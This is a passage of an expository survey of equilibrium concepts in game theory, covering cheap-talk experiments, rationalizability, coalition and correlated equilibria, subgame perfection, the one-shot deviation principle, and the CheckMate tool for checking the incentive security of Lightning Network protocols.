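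Experiments give some support to each side. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had volunteers in Manchester play ten rounds, each with a new partner. In some sessions both players announced their intentions before choosing. One game had Aumann's structure, with payoffs of 700, 900, 0 and 1,000 in place of 7, 8, 0 and 9. In a comparison game, the safe action earned 800 whatever the partner did, so someone who meant to play safe gained nothing by misleading the partner. When both players had announced the better equilibrium, they went on to play it 137 times out of 148 in the comparison game, but only 32 times out of 130 in the game with Aumann's structure. After such an agreement, players in the second group chose the risky action only about half the time. As in Aumann's game, the risky action is better only if the partner chooses it with probability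 above 7/8, so on average players gained by breaking the agreement.

Charness got a very different result in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, on paper, and one of the three versions of the game used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Across the three versions, 315 messages announced B, and both players chose B after 282 of them. Without messages, players chose B between 29 and 40 per cent of the time, depending on the version. The senders did not simply feel bound by their messages, since in a Prisoner's Dilemma most of them promised to cooperate and only about one in ten of those did. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction, as Farrell had suggested.

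The two studies differ in several ways, such as whether one player or both sent messages, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. But the results of both are hard to reconcile with the idea that an agreement will hold just because it passes the one-player test. Whether an agreement holds also seems to depend on what a player who plans to break it would want the others to believe.

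### What rational players can deduce

Perhaps the players do not need to talk. If they are all rational and can all work out what the others will do, each plays a best response to the others' actual strategies, which is a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is how they could work this out. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) determined how much the players have to know. They call a player rational if the player's choice maximises expected payoff given the player's beliefs, and they say a player knows something if the player assigns it probability 1. Players have mutual knowledge of a fact if they all know it, and common knowledge if they also all know that they all know it, and so on without end.

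Their simplest result is that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, and no player needs to know that the others are rational.

The conditions for mixed equilibria are more demanding. Aumann and Brandenburger treat a player's mixed strategy as a conjecture, meaning the probabilities that other players assign to that player's possible choices, so the player need not randomise. With two players, mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of both players' rationality and of both conjectures guarantees that the conjectures form an equilibrium. Suppose the players are Rowena and Colin, and Colin thinks Rowena may play a. He knows her payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational, so a must be a best response to that conjecture. The same reasoning applies to Rowena's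 conjecture about Colin. Every strategy that has positive probability in one conjecture is therefore a best response to the other, as a mixed equilibrium requires.

With three or more players, these conditions are not enough for equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger add a third player, Matt, to a game in which Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies. Matt can take a sure 2 or bet that the coins will match, which pays 3 if they do and 0 if not. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads with probability 1/2, so the coins match half the time, the bet pays 1.5 on average, and Matt takes the sure 2. But suppose Matt thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, yet believes the coins will match three times in four. He then expects 2.25 from the bet, so he rationally takes it. Everyone agrees about what each individual player will do, and all of this can be common knowledge,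 yet the conjectures do not form an equilibrium.

Two further conditions rule this out. One is a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. The other is common knowledge of the conjectures, including each player's beliefs about how the others' choices are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that both conditions are needed, and that mutual knowledge of the conjectures, even to a high order, cannot replace common knowledge.

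To show how someone could know another person's conjecture, they describe a car buyer who knows the statistics that the salesman has seen about how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They do not want to make too much of this example. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players may reach an equilibrium by accident.

Rationality alone implies much less. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently defined rationalizability in 1984. The first step in finding the rationalizable strategies is to delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. The next is to delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the others' remaining strategies, and this is repeated until no more can be deleted. The strategies left are exactly those that players can choose when there is common belief in rationality,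 which means that all players are rational, all believe this, all believe that all believe it, and so on.

How much this excludes depends on the game. In the traveler's dilemma of the previous section, naming 300 dollars is not a best response to any belief. Once both travelers rule out 300, 299 is not a best response either, and after 120 rounds only 180 remains. This is also the equilibrium, but most of the students who answered the question did not choose it.

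In the contribution game, by contrast, both strategies are rationalizable. Contributing is a best response to the belief that exactly one other player will contribute, and abstaining is a best response to the belief that nobody will. Common belief in rationality is therefore compatible with all eight pure profiles, including one in which a player contributes alone, expecting another to contribute, and loses 1. Equilibrium also requires the players' beliefs to be correct, which rationality does not guarantee.

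### Where repeated adjustment comes to rest

Players may come to hold correct beliefs through experience. Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis offers an interpretation based on this, which he called mass action. Each position in the game has a population of participants, and chance repeatedly brings together one from each population to play. The participants need not understand the game. They only have to learn from experience how well their own pure strategies do. The economists Reinhard Selten and Jörgen Weibull discussed this interpretation at the 1994 Nobel seminar, published in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

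Suppose the frequency of each strategy in each population settles down. If participants in different positions do not coordinate, the probability of meeting a given combination of strategies is the product of their frequencies, as with independent mixed strategies. Participants who have learned which strategies do best against these frequencies use only those strategies. The frequencies then form a Nash equilibrium, even though no individual randomises. Holding the others fixed is also natural here, because one person's switch hardly changes the frequencies in a large population, and the other participants respond to those frequencies.

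In the contribution game, suppose that all three players come from one large population in which a share p contributes. Contributing does better than abstaining when p is between 0.211 and 0.789, the probabilities in the two symmetric mixed equilibria. If people move towards whichever action does better, a population that starts in this range rises to 0.789, and one that starts above 0.789 falls to it. A population that starts below 0.211 ends with nobody contributing. The shares 0, 0.211 and 0.789 all pass the one-player test, but even a slight disturbance drives the population away from 0.211.

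Clark, Kay and Sefton observed a similar movement in a third game, in which the risky action pays more only if over three-quarters of the others choose it. In a session without announcements, half the participants chose it in the first round, and nobody did after the sixth. Play reached the equilibrium that was worse for everybody.

The mass-action argument assumes that the frequencies of play have settled, but they may not settle. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave a two-player game in which players who always respond optimally to their opponent's past frequencies cycle for ever. The argument therefore implies that if play settles, it must settle at an equilibrium, but not that play will settle.

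### When the others react

All these arguments assume that the other players keep their strategies when one player switches. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. Its players are translucent, meaning that others may notice when a player changes plans and change their own in response.

In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p. Whatever the other does, each firm gains r by suing, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both to sue. But each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm believes that a decision to sue will leak with probability ε and that the other firm will then sue too. If the other firm otherwise holds back, suing is worth r − εp, which is negative when εp is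 greater than r. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 100 and a 2 per cent chance of a leak, a firm that sues can expect to lose 1, so both firms hold back.

To make this general, let μ be player i's belief about what the others will do if i plays sᵢ, and let μ′ be i's belief about what they would do if i switched to tᵢ. Player i is rational if, for every tᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ, μ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, μ′).

The ordinary test is the special case in which μ′ always equals μ. Halpern and Pass prove that if a switch never changes the other players' strategies or beliefs, their version of common belief in rationality again gives the rationalizable strategies. If players may believe anything about how the others would react, a strategy drops out only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst possible payoff. Players then repeat the comparison with the strategies that remain. Not suing survives because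 its best payoff is 0 and the worst payoff from suing, r − p, is negative.

Halpern and Pass also define a version of equilibrium for translucent players. A profile qualifies if its strategies survive this process and each player gets at least what they could guarantee for themselves. In the contribution game no strategy drops out, and a player can guarantee 0 by abstaining, so the only profiles that fail are those with a lone contributor, who gets less than 0. All three players contributing is therefore an equilibrium under this definition. It fails the ordinary test because each player would gain by stopping while the others continued, but a translucent player may believe that the others would stop too.

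This definition is very permissive because a player's beliefs about reactions need no evidence. The alternative is to write the reactions into the strategies and keep the ordinary test. In program equilibrium, proposed by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such program stays quiet if the other program is identical to it and informs otherwise. If both players submit this program, both stay quiet, and anyone who submits a different program faces an opponent who informs. The test still holds the other player's program fixed, but the action that program chooses depends on what the deviator submits.

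Halpern and Pass object that this approach requires the players to know each other's programs. They also considered modelling leaks directly, and found that this requires a probability for each leak and strategies that cover an unlimited series of reactions to reactions. Game graphs avoid part of this problem because their rules determine what the players see. Strategies in these games respond to the history of play, so the other players' moves can change after a deviation even though their strategies stay fixed. Whether they would carry out a response that lowers their own payoff is a separate question, which arises for any deviation after the game has begun.

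### Deviations by groups

Players who can meet to agree on a profile can also meet to plan a joint departure from it. In 1959, Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as a profile from which no coalition, meaning any group of one or more players, can switch together in a way that makes every member strictly better off while everyone else's strategies stay the same. In symbols, a profile s fails if there is a coalition C with joint strategies t_C such that

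uᵢ(t_C, s₋C) > uᵢ(s) for every i in C.

Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a single player also counts as a coalition.

The contribution game has nine Nash equilibria, and only the three in which exactly two players contribute are strong. The equilibrium in which nobody contributes is not strong, because any two players can contribute together and get 2 each instead of 0. When exactly two players contribute, the abstainer already gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, and so cannot gain by joining any coalition. The two contributors get 2 each, and neither can get more while the third player abstains, whatever the two of them do.

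In every mixed equilibrium, some group of players can gain by deviating together. In the two symmetric ones, each player expects less than 2, and all three would get 2 if they all contributed for certain. In the other three, the two players who randomise expect 2 each. If both raise their probability of contributing from 2/3 to 5/6, each expects about 2.08. Neither could gain by raising it alone, because each is indifferent between contributing and not contributing.

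Because the test is stronger, many games have no strong equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both suspects to inform. Both would do better by staying quiet together, so this equilibrium is not strong. But the joint deviation would not last, because each suspect would then gain by informing. The definition of strong equilibrium thus rules out a profile because of a plan that the deviators would abandon.

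Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston removed this asymmetry in 1987 with coalition-proof equilibrium, which considers only self-enforcing deviations. The definition starts with single players and builds up to larger groups. A single player's strategy is coalition-proof if it is a best response. For a larger group, a profile is self-enforcing if, for every smaller group within it, that group's part of the profile is coalition-proof while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. The profile is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile is strictly better for every member of the group.

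For two players, this means an equilibrium where no other equilibrium is better for both, so both suspects informing passes. In Aumann's game, (B, B) passes and (A, A) fails, so the concept selects the agreement that Aumann thought talk could not secure. It assumes that players will keep any agreement that nobody gains by breaking. In the contribution game, nobody contributing still fails, because if two players switch to contributing, neither will go back, since stopping would cut their payoff from 2 to 0.

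A finite two-player game always has a coalition-proof equilibrium, since the equilibrium with the highest total payoff qualifies. With three players there may be none. Suppose three people each name one of the others as a partner, and two people who name each other become a pair. Player 1 prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. Each player gets 2 for being paired with their preferred partner, 1 for being paired with the other person, and 0 for being left out. If players 1 and 2 are a pair, player 2 and the left-out player 3 both gain by pairing up, and then neither wants to go back. The other two pairs break up in the same way. In the only other equilibrium, each player names their preferred partner with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. Any two of them can do better by agreeing to name each other.

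Computer scientists who design protocols often want protection against groups up to a certain size and against participants who behave irrationally. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern defined both kinds of protection in 2006, in work on protocols for sharing secrets. A profile is k-resilient if no coalition of at most k players can deviate so that even one member gains. This is stricter than Aumann's condition for coalitions of the same size, because it also covers cases where one member controls the others or pays them to take part. A profile is t-immune if no t players, whatever they do, can make any of the others worse off. A profile is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and a coalition of k cannot gain while t others misbehave. A Nash equilibrium is a (1, 0)-robust profile.

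A profile can meet some of these requirements and fail others. When exactly two players contribute, the profile is a strong equilibrium but is not 2-resilient. A contributor and the abstainer can swap roles, which raises the former contributor's payoff from 2 to 3 but lowers the other's from 3 to 2. The profile is also not 1-immune, because if one contributor fails to pay, the other loses 1. The profile in which nobody contributes is immune to any number of faulty players, since an unexpected contribution never hurts an abstainer, but it is not 2-resilient. It is not even (1, 1)-robust, because if one faulty player contributes, another gains by contributing too. No pure profile of this game is 2-resilient.

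Brice studies strong secure equilibrium on game graphs. In such an equilibrium, no coalition can harm another player without also harming one of its own members.

### Deviating from a recommendation

Correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, keeps to deviations by one player but drops the assumption that players choose independently. A device draws a whole profile a from a probability distribution μ that all the players know, and privately tells each player only their own part, aᵢ. A player can obey or disobey, and may decide differently for different recommendations. A deviation is therefore a rule d that assigns an action to each recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every rule d,

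Σₐ μ(a) · uᵢ(a) ≥ Σₐ μ(a) · uᵢ(d(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ).

In the contribution game, the device could choose each of the three pairs with probability 1/3 and tell its members to contribute. A player told to contribute knows that exactly one other player will contribute, and so would lose 2 by abstaining. A player told to abstain knows that the other two will provide the good. Each player's expected payoff is 7/3, and no player is always the one who abstains. The players could do the same without a device by using a public random draw to choose among the three equilibria.

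Private recommendations can go further, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. The game has two pure equilibria, each with one driver swerving, and a mixed one in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and expects about 4.67. Suppose the device picks, with equal probability, one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver swerves. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so obeying brings an average of 4 and driving on brings 3.5. A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other will swerve, so obeying brings 7 and swerving brings 6. Each expects 5, so together they expect 10, more than in any Nash equilibrium or lottery over Nash equilibria.

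As Frahm notes, a Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the strategies are independent, so every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. However, more outcomes pass the test than with Nash equilibrium, and someone has to provide the private recommendations. Farrell and Rabin point out that ordinary conversation usually lacks a mediator who can pass on only part of what each side says. Without a mediator, both players hear the same words, but Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, shows that public talk can still achieve more than public coin tosses when the players differ in which messages they can produce or understand and are unsure of each other's limits. In Chicken, such talk can bring about every correlated equilibrium.

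## Deviations later in the game and non-credible threats

The test for Nash equilibrium holds the other players' planned responses fixed, even if those players would do worse by carrying them out. A profile can therefore pass because of a threat that a player would have no reason to carry out.

The a-b-c graph, where both players get 1 if the token stays at b forever and 0 otherwise, has such an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 always stays at a, and player 2 would move to c as soon as the token reached b. Both get 0. If player 1 moves to b instead, player 2 moves to c and player 1 still gets 0. If player 2 changes strategy, the payoffs stay the same because the token never reaches b. Neither player has a profitable deviation, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although both would get 1 if player 1 moved to b and player 2 stayed there.

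The equilibrium depends on player 2's threat to leave b. If the token reached b, player 2 would get 0 by carrying out the threat and 1 by abandoning it. A threat is non-credible if the player who makes it would do better not to carry it out when the time came.

*Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new company deciding whether to enter a market that an established company controls. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the established company keeps the whole profit p > 0. If it enters, the established company can share the market, which gives each p/2, or start a price war, in which each loses a > 0. The new company entering and the established one sharing is a Nash equilibrium. So is the new company staying out because the established one would respond with a price war, even though a price war would leave the established company p/2 + a worse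 off than sharing.

### Subgames

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965 that excludes such equilibria. A subgame is what remains of a game after a given history. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach if they follow the profile. In symbols, for every history h, every player i and every strategy tᵢ,

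uᵢ(s | h) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ | h),

where uᵢ(s | h) is player i's payoff if h has happened and everyone follows s from then on. The whole game is the subgame in which nothing has happened yet, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

In the a-b-c graph, the profile in which player 1 stays at a forever fails this test, because player 2 gains 1 by staying at b in the subgame that starts when the token arrives there. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 2 must stay at b whatever happened before. Player 1 must then plan to leave a at some point, however long the token has already been there. So both players get 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

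The test also applies to what a player plans to do after their own mistakes. Suppose player 2 always stays at b, and player 1 plans to go to b at once but to stay at a forever if the token is still there after one round. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium and give both players their best payoff. They aren't subgame-perfect, because player 1 would gain by leaving if the token were still at a after one round.

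When players cannot see all the earlier moves, some parts of a game tree do not count as subgames. The histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move form an information set. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) requires that no information set contain histories from both inside and outside a subgame. If one player in Matching Pennies places a coin first and covers it, the other player cannot tell which side is up, so the only subgame is the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium of this game is therefore subgame perfect.

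### Testing one move at a time

Checking that a profile is subgame-perfect does not require testing every deviation in every subgame. A one-shot deviation changes a player's move after a single history and follows the original strategy everywhere else. According to the one-shot deviation principle, a profile of a finite game in which players observe all earlier moves is subgame-perfect if and only if no player has a profitable one-shot deviation in the subgame that starts with the changed move. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) proves a version for games in which players can revise their planned actions until a deadline.

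A one-shot deviation is a deviation, so a profile with no profitable deviation in any subgame has no profitable one-shot deviation. For the converse, suppose that a profile s has no profitable one-shot deviation, but that player i has a profitable deviation t in some subgame. Since the game is finite, t changes finitely many moves. Take one of these changes that no other change can follow. From that point on, t is a one-shot deviation, so it gives player i no more than s does. Undoing the change therefore cannot lower player i's payoff, and the resulting strategy is still better for player i than the original one. Repeating this step eventually undoes every change, which would make the original strategy better than itself. This is a contradiction, so t cannot exist.

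The one-shot deviation test has to cover histories that the plan never reaches. Suppose a single player can take a payoff of 1 now, or continue and then choose between 0 and 2. The player plans to take 1 now but would choose 0 after continuing. Changing only the first choice lowers the payoff to 0, and changing only the second leaves it at 1, but changing both raises it to 2. The test finds the problem at the second choice, where 2 is better than 0.

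The proof also assumes that players can compare any two outcomes, so if a change does not bring a strictly better outcome, undoing it brings one at least as good. This may not hold when preferences are incomplete, which is why backward induction failed in the earlier example of a choice between x now and y or z later.

### Backward induction

Backward induction, which works from the last decisions to the first, uses the principle to build an equilibrium as well as to check one. At each decision, it selects the best move for the player whose turn it is, taking the later choices as settled.

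Suppose the three players in the contribution game decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions. Contributing still costs 1, and everyone still gets 3 if at least two contribute. The game tree has seven decision points. The table shows what the player about to move gets from each choice, given the choices already worked out for later players.

| Who moves, and after what | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from abstaining | Best choice |
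|---|---|---|---|
| Player 3, after two contributions | 2 | 3 | abstain |
| Player 3, after one contribution (two histories) | 2 | 0 | contribute |
| Player 3, after none | −1 | 0 | abstain |
| Player 2, after player 1 contributed | 2 | 3 | abstain |
| Player 2, after player 1 abstained | 2 | 0 | contribute |
| Player 1, at the start | 2 | 3 | abstain |

Player 1 abstains and the other two contribute, so moving first is an advantage. Each row compares two moves while keeping all later play fixed, which is a one-shot test. By the one-shot deviation principle, these tests are enough to show that the resulting profile is subgame-perfect. It is the only such profile because no row has a tie.

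In one of the game's other Nash equilibria, players 1 and 2 contribute and player 3 does not, regardless of earlier moves. If player 1 or player 2 abstained, player 3 would still refuse and the good would not be provided, so neither gains by abstaining. But player 3's threat to refuse is not credible, because after exactly one contribution player 3 gets 2 by contributing and 0 by refusing.

Even in this small tree, the principle reduces the number of deviations to test for one profile from 31 to 7. Player 1 has 2 strategies, player 2 has 4 and player 3 has 16, so a direct check tests 19 deviations in the whole game, 4 in each of the two subgames after player 1's move, and 1 in each of the four subgames where only player 3 is left to move.

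Checking only one-shot deviations saves much more work in longer games. Suppose two players choose between two actions in each of three rounds, moving simultaneously but seeing the results of earlier rounds. Each player has to plan for 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations and so has 2²¹, or about two million, strategies. A direct check would test more than four million deviations across both players, of which only 42 are one-shot deviations.

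People may not reason this way. In 1978 Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns that faces a possible competitor in each town, one after another. In the last town, a price war would only cost money, so the store would share the market. Since this is foreseeable, a price war in the 19th town would not scare off the last competitor, so the store would share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights. Yet Selten found it more convincing that the store would fight early competitors to deter later ones. Backward induction assumes that players would still expect everyone to follow it after seeing a move that it rules out, but a competitor who has watched the store fight five price wars may well expect a sixth.

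### Games without a last move

In a game that never ends, a deviation can change infinitely many moves, so there may be no last change to undo. The proof still works if the distant future has little effect on payoffs. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole call this condition continuity at infinity. It requires that a player's payoffs from any two plays that agree on the first n moves differ by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

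Discounted sums satisfy this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and shrink by a factor λ at each step, two plays that agree for n steps differ in payoff by at most λⁿ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, this is less than 0.01 after 66 steps. So a player who gains 0.01 from an endless deviation could return to the original strategy after 66 steps and still keep part of the gain. The proof for finite games applies to this shortened deviation because it changes only finitely many moves. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) uses a similar cutoff to prove that a profile is subgame-perfect.

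Suppose the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma play infinitely many rounds, with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 in each round and a discount factor λ. Each stays quiet as long as both have always done so, and otherwise informs. Although there are infinitely many histories, there are only two cases to test.

- If nobody has informed yet, staying quiet is worth 2/(1 − λ), and informing is worth 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + λ/(1 − λ). Informing is not profitable when λ is at least 1/2.
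- If somebody has informed, a player who stays quiet for one round gets 0 instead of 1 in that round, and nothing changes afterwards.

So this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when λ is at least 1/2. Unlike player 2's threat in the a-b-c graph, the threat to inform for ever is credible, because each player does best by carrying it out if the other does.

Without continuity at infinity, the one-shot deviation principle can fail even with a single player. Suppose a player chooses A or B in every round forever, and gets 1 if A occurs infinitely often and 0 otherwise. The strategy "always B" gives 0. After any history, choosing A once and then returning to B still gives 0, and so does choosing A a million times before returning to B. No one-shot deviation is profitable, but "always A" gives 1. The proof fails here because it relies on a last deviation, and "always A" differs from "always B" in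 every round.

This is a Büchi goal, and the same problem affects co-Büchi, parity and mean-payoff goals, because their payoffs do not depend on any finite beginning of the play. It also affects safety goals. A player who can stay in a safe place but plans to leave at the next opportunity gains nothing by staying one more time, though never leaving would win. The principle does hold for reachability goals, even though their payoffs can change abruptly, because a winning deviation must reach the target after finitely many steps, and the player can then return to the original strategy.

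Continuity at infinity is sufficient but not necessary for the one-shot deviation principle. According to *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012), the textbook conditions amount to discounting beyond some finite horizon. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) uses a weaker condition called lower-convergence, and notes that Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger derived subgame perfection from one-shot tests in 2017 under a very similar assumption. Algorithms can use other methods to check subgame perfection on game graphs where the principle fails.

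### CheckMate and blockchain protocols

Designers of a protocol that handles money want to know whether any user could profit by departing from it. *CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that tests this automatically on finite game trees in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The tool takes as input the tree and an honest history, the path the protocol's designers intend. Payoffs can be symbols, such as a for an account balance or f for a fee, so one analysis covers every balance and fee that meets the stated conditions. Infinitesimal payoffs, smaller than any amount of money, represent minor drawbacks and benefits, such as the inconvenience of waiting.

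CheckMate tests four properties:

- Weak immunity: a player who follows the strategy never ends up with a negative payoff, whatever the others do.
- Weaker immunity: the same, but ignoring infinitesimal losses.
- Collusion resilience: no group short of all the players can increase its total payoff by deviating together. Since only the total matters, one member may lose as long as the others gain more.
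- Practicality: the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

For each property, CheckMate looks for a profile that leads to the honest history and has the property. It writes the question as a logical formula with a variable for each possible move and passes it to Z3, a program that determines whether such formulas have a solution. The formula for practicality uses one-shot tests, which compare the chosen move at each history with each alternative, assuming that everyone follows the profile afterwards. If the answer depends on which of two symbolic payoffs is larger, CheckMate splits the problem into cases and looks for a profile in each. The splitting always ends, because a finite tree has only finitely many payoffs to order.

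The main test cases come from the Lightning Network, a system for fast Bitcoin payments. Two users lock money in a shared channel and pay each other through it, and the blockchain records only the opening and closing of the channel. In a simplified model of closing, user A has three options:

- Close alone and honestly. Both users get a small benefit α, but A also bears a small cost ε for waiting.
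- Propose a joint closing. If B signs, both get α. If B ignores the proposal, their money stays locked, so A loses a and B loses b.
- Close with a false balance that takes d from B. If B does nothing, A keeps the d. If B proves the fraud, B receives all of A's money, a, minus a fee f.

Backward induction starts with B. B signs a joint closing, because α is better than −b. B also proves a fraud if the fee is less than a + d, so the threat of punishment is credible. A then expects α from a joint closing, α − ε from closing alone and −a from cheating, and therefore proposes a joint closing. Closing alone is honest but isn't subgame-perfect, and CheckMate returns the joint closing as the counterexample. The joint closing is practical and collusion resilient but fails weak immunity, because A gets −a if B refuses to sign and has no further move in this simplified tree.

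The full closing model has 221 nodes and about 16 trillion profiles, and the joint closing passes all the tests in it. The model assumes that each user's balance covers the fee, among other conditions taken from an earlier analysis. When Brugger and colleagues removed these assumptions, CheckMate recovered the fee condition and found a less restrictive condition for practicality than the earlier analysis used.

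The other protocol routes a payment from A to B through intermediaries, each of whom earns a fee. Each payer locks money that the next person can claim by presenting a secret that B created. The secret normally travels back along the whole chain. In the Wormhole attack, which security researchers already knew about, the last of three intermediaries passes the secret directly to the first, skipping the middle one. The two colluders share three fees instead of two, minus a small cost of waiting. In the simplified model with five players, the honest history is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so nobody gains by deviating alone. CheckMate found 16 counterexamples to collusion resilience, including the Wormhole attack.

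The table gives the results for the larger models from *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) and the two other CheckMate papers.

| Model and honest history | Nodes in the tree | Weak immunity | Weaker immunity | Collusion resilience | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing alone | 221 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Closing jointly | 221 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
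| Routing, 3 players | 21,688 | no | yes | no | no |
| Unlocking phase of routing, 5 players | 36,113 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Routing, 4 players | 144,342,306 | no | yes | no | no |

An honest user of the routing protocol can therefore lose time, but not money they already hold. For the five-player unlocking phase, Rain and colleagues found that making the protocol secure would require changing its structure, because no restriction on the size of the fees or payments would be enough.

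CheckMate can use a different profile for each property, so "yes" answers for different properties may rest on different profiles. In the market example, staying out passes the collusion resilience test because the established company could start a price war if the new company entered. Bocevska and colleagues acknowledge that one would not usually do this. The result depends on the same non-credible threat as the Nash equilibrium, and only the practicality test rules it out. Practicality is therefore necessary to establish that players would follow the protocol, but it does not protect against colluding groups, as the Wormhole attack shows.

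Bocevska and colleagues could analyse the largest model in the table because they changed the method to work up the tree, as backward induction does. For practicality, their version, CheckMate2.0, records which payoffs can result from subgame-perfect play in each subtree and passes only these upwards. There may be more than one such payoff because players can be indifferent. The full tree for four-player routing would not fit into 200 gigabytes of storage, so they generated 1,440 subtrees one at a time, analysed each and kept only the results, which left a tree of 1,836 nodes. On an unpruned model of noughts and crosses with 549,946 nodes, the new version tested practicality in 37 seconds, while the old one had not finished after eight hours. The new version was slower for the joint closing, taking 2.1 seconds instead of 0.3, because it made many more case distinctions.

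These results depend on how accurate the game trees are, and experts have to build the trees from the protocols. Bocevska (2025) notes in *Extending Game Theoretic Security of Blockchain* that existing tools also cannot represent events outside the players' control, such as changes in prices or exchange rates. In the closing model, for example, the money in the channel is worth the same however long A waits.

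## Checking a given profile from its payoffs

CheckMate searches all the profiles that lead to an intended history. The profile check is simpler, since it only decides whether one given profile is a Nash equilibrium. When a table lists the payoffs, this takes little more work than reading it.

A table for n players with m actions each has mⁿ pure profiles and n payoffs per profile, or n · mⁿ payoffs in total. To check a pure profile, an algorithm takes one player at a time, keeps the other players' actions fixed, and compares the player's current payoff with the payoff from each of the m − 1 other actions. If any of those payoffs is higher, the player has a profitable deviation. If no player has one, the profile is an equilibrium. The check takes n(m − 1) comparisons. With ten players and three actions each, the table has 590,490 payoffs, and the check reads only 30 of them.

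If players randomise, the algorithm must first compute expected payoffs. For player i and action a, it goes through every combination of the others' actions, multiplies i's payoff by the probability of that combination, and adds up the products. Player i has m actions and the others have mⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so over all players the algorithm uses each number in the table once. Player i's current payoff is the average of i's m expected payoffs, weighted by the probabilities in i's strategy.

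Suppose player 3 contributes for certain in two profiles of the contribution game. Players 1 and 2 each contribute with probability 1/2 in the first profile and 2/3 in the second.

| Probability for players 1 and 2 | Player | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from abstaining | Current payoff | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 5/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 0 |
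| 2/3 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 0 |

The profile with probability 2/3 is a Nash equilibrium. The profile with probability 1/2 is not, because player 1 or player 2 would gain 1/4 by contributing for certain.

### Why pure deviations are enough

The algorithm tests only pure deviations, although a player also has infinitely many mixed ones. As Nash noted, the pure ones are enough because payoffs are linear in each player's mixed strategy. For any mixed strategy tᵢ,

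uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = Σₐ tᵢ(a) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ).

The right side is an average of the payoffs from pure actions, so if tᵢ is a profitable deviation, at least one of the actions in tᵢ is too.

The same formula applies to the strategy sᵢ that player i already uses. In an equilibrium, i's current payoff equals the best payoff that any action offers against s₋ᵢ. But the current payoff is an average over the actions that i uses, and an average equals the maximum only if every action with positive probability reaches it. Conversely, if all the actions that i uses are best responses, i's payoff is already the maximum. A profile s is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every player i and all actions a and b,

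if uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ), then sᵢ(b) = 0.

The support condition requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to be a best response. An algorithm can check this without the current payoffs by finding each player's best actions and checking whether the player ever uses a worse one. The first profile above fails because players 1 and 2 sometimes abstain although contributing gives them a higher payoff. In an exact check, the support condition always agrees with the comparison against the current payoff, but the two can disagree if the check tolerates small gains.

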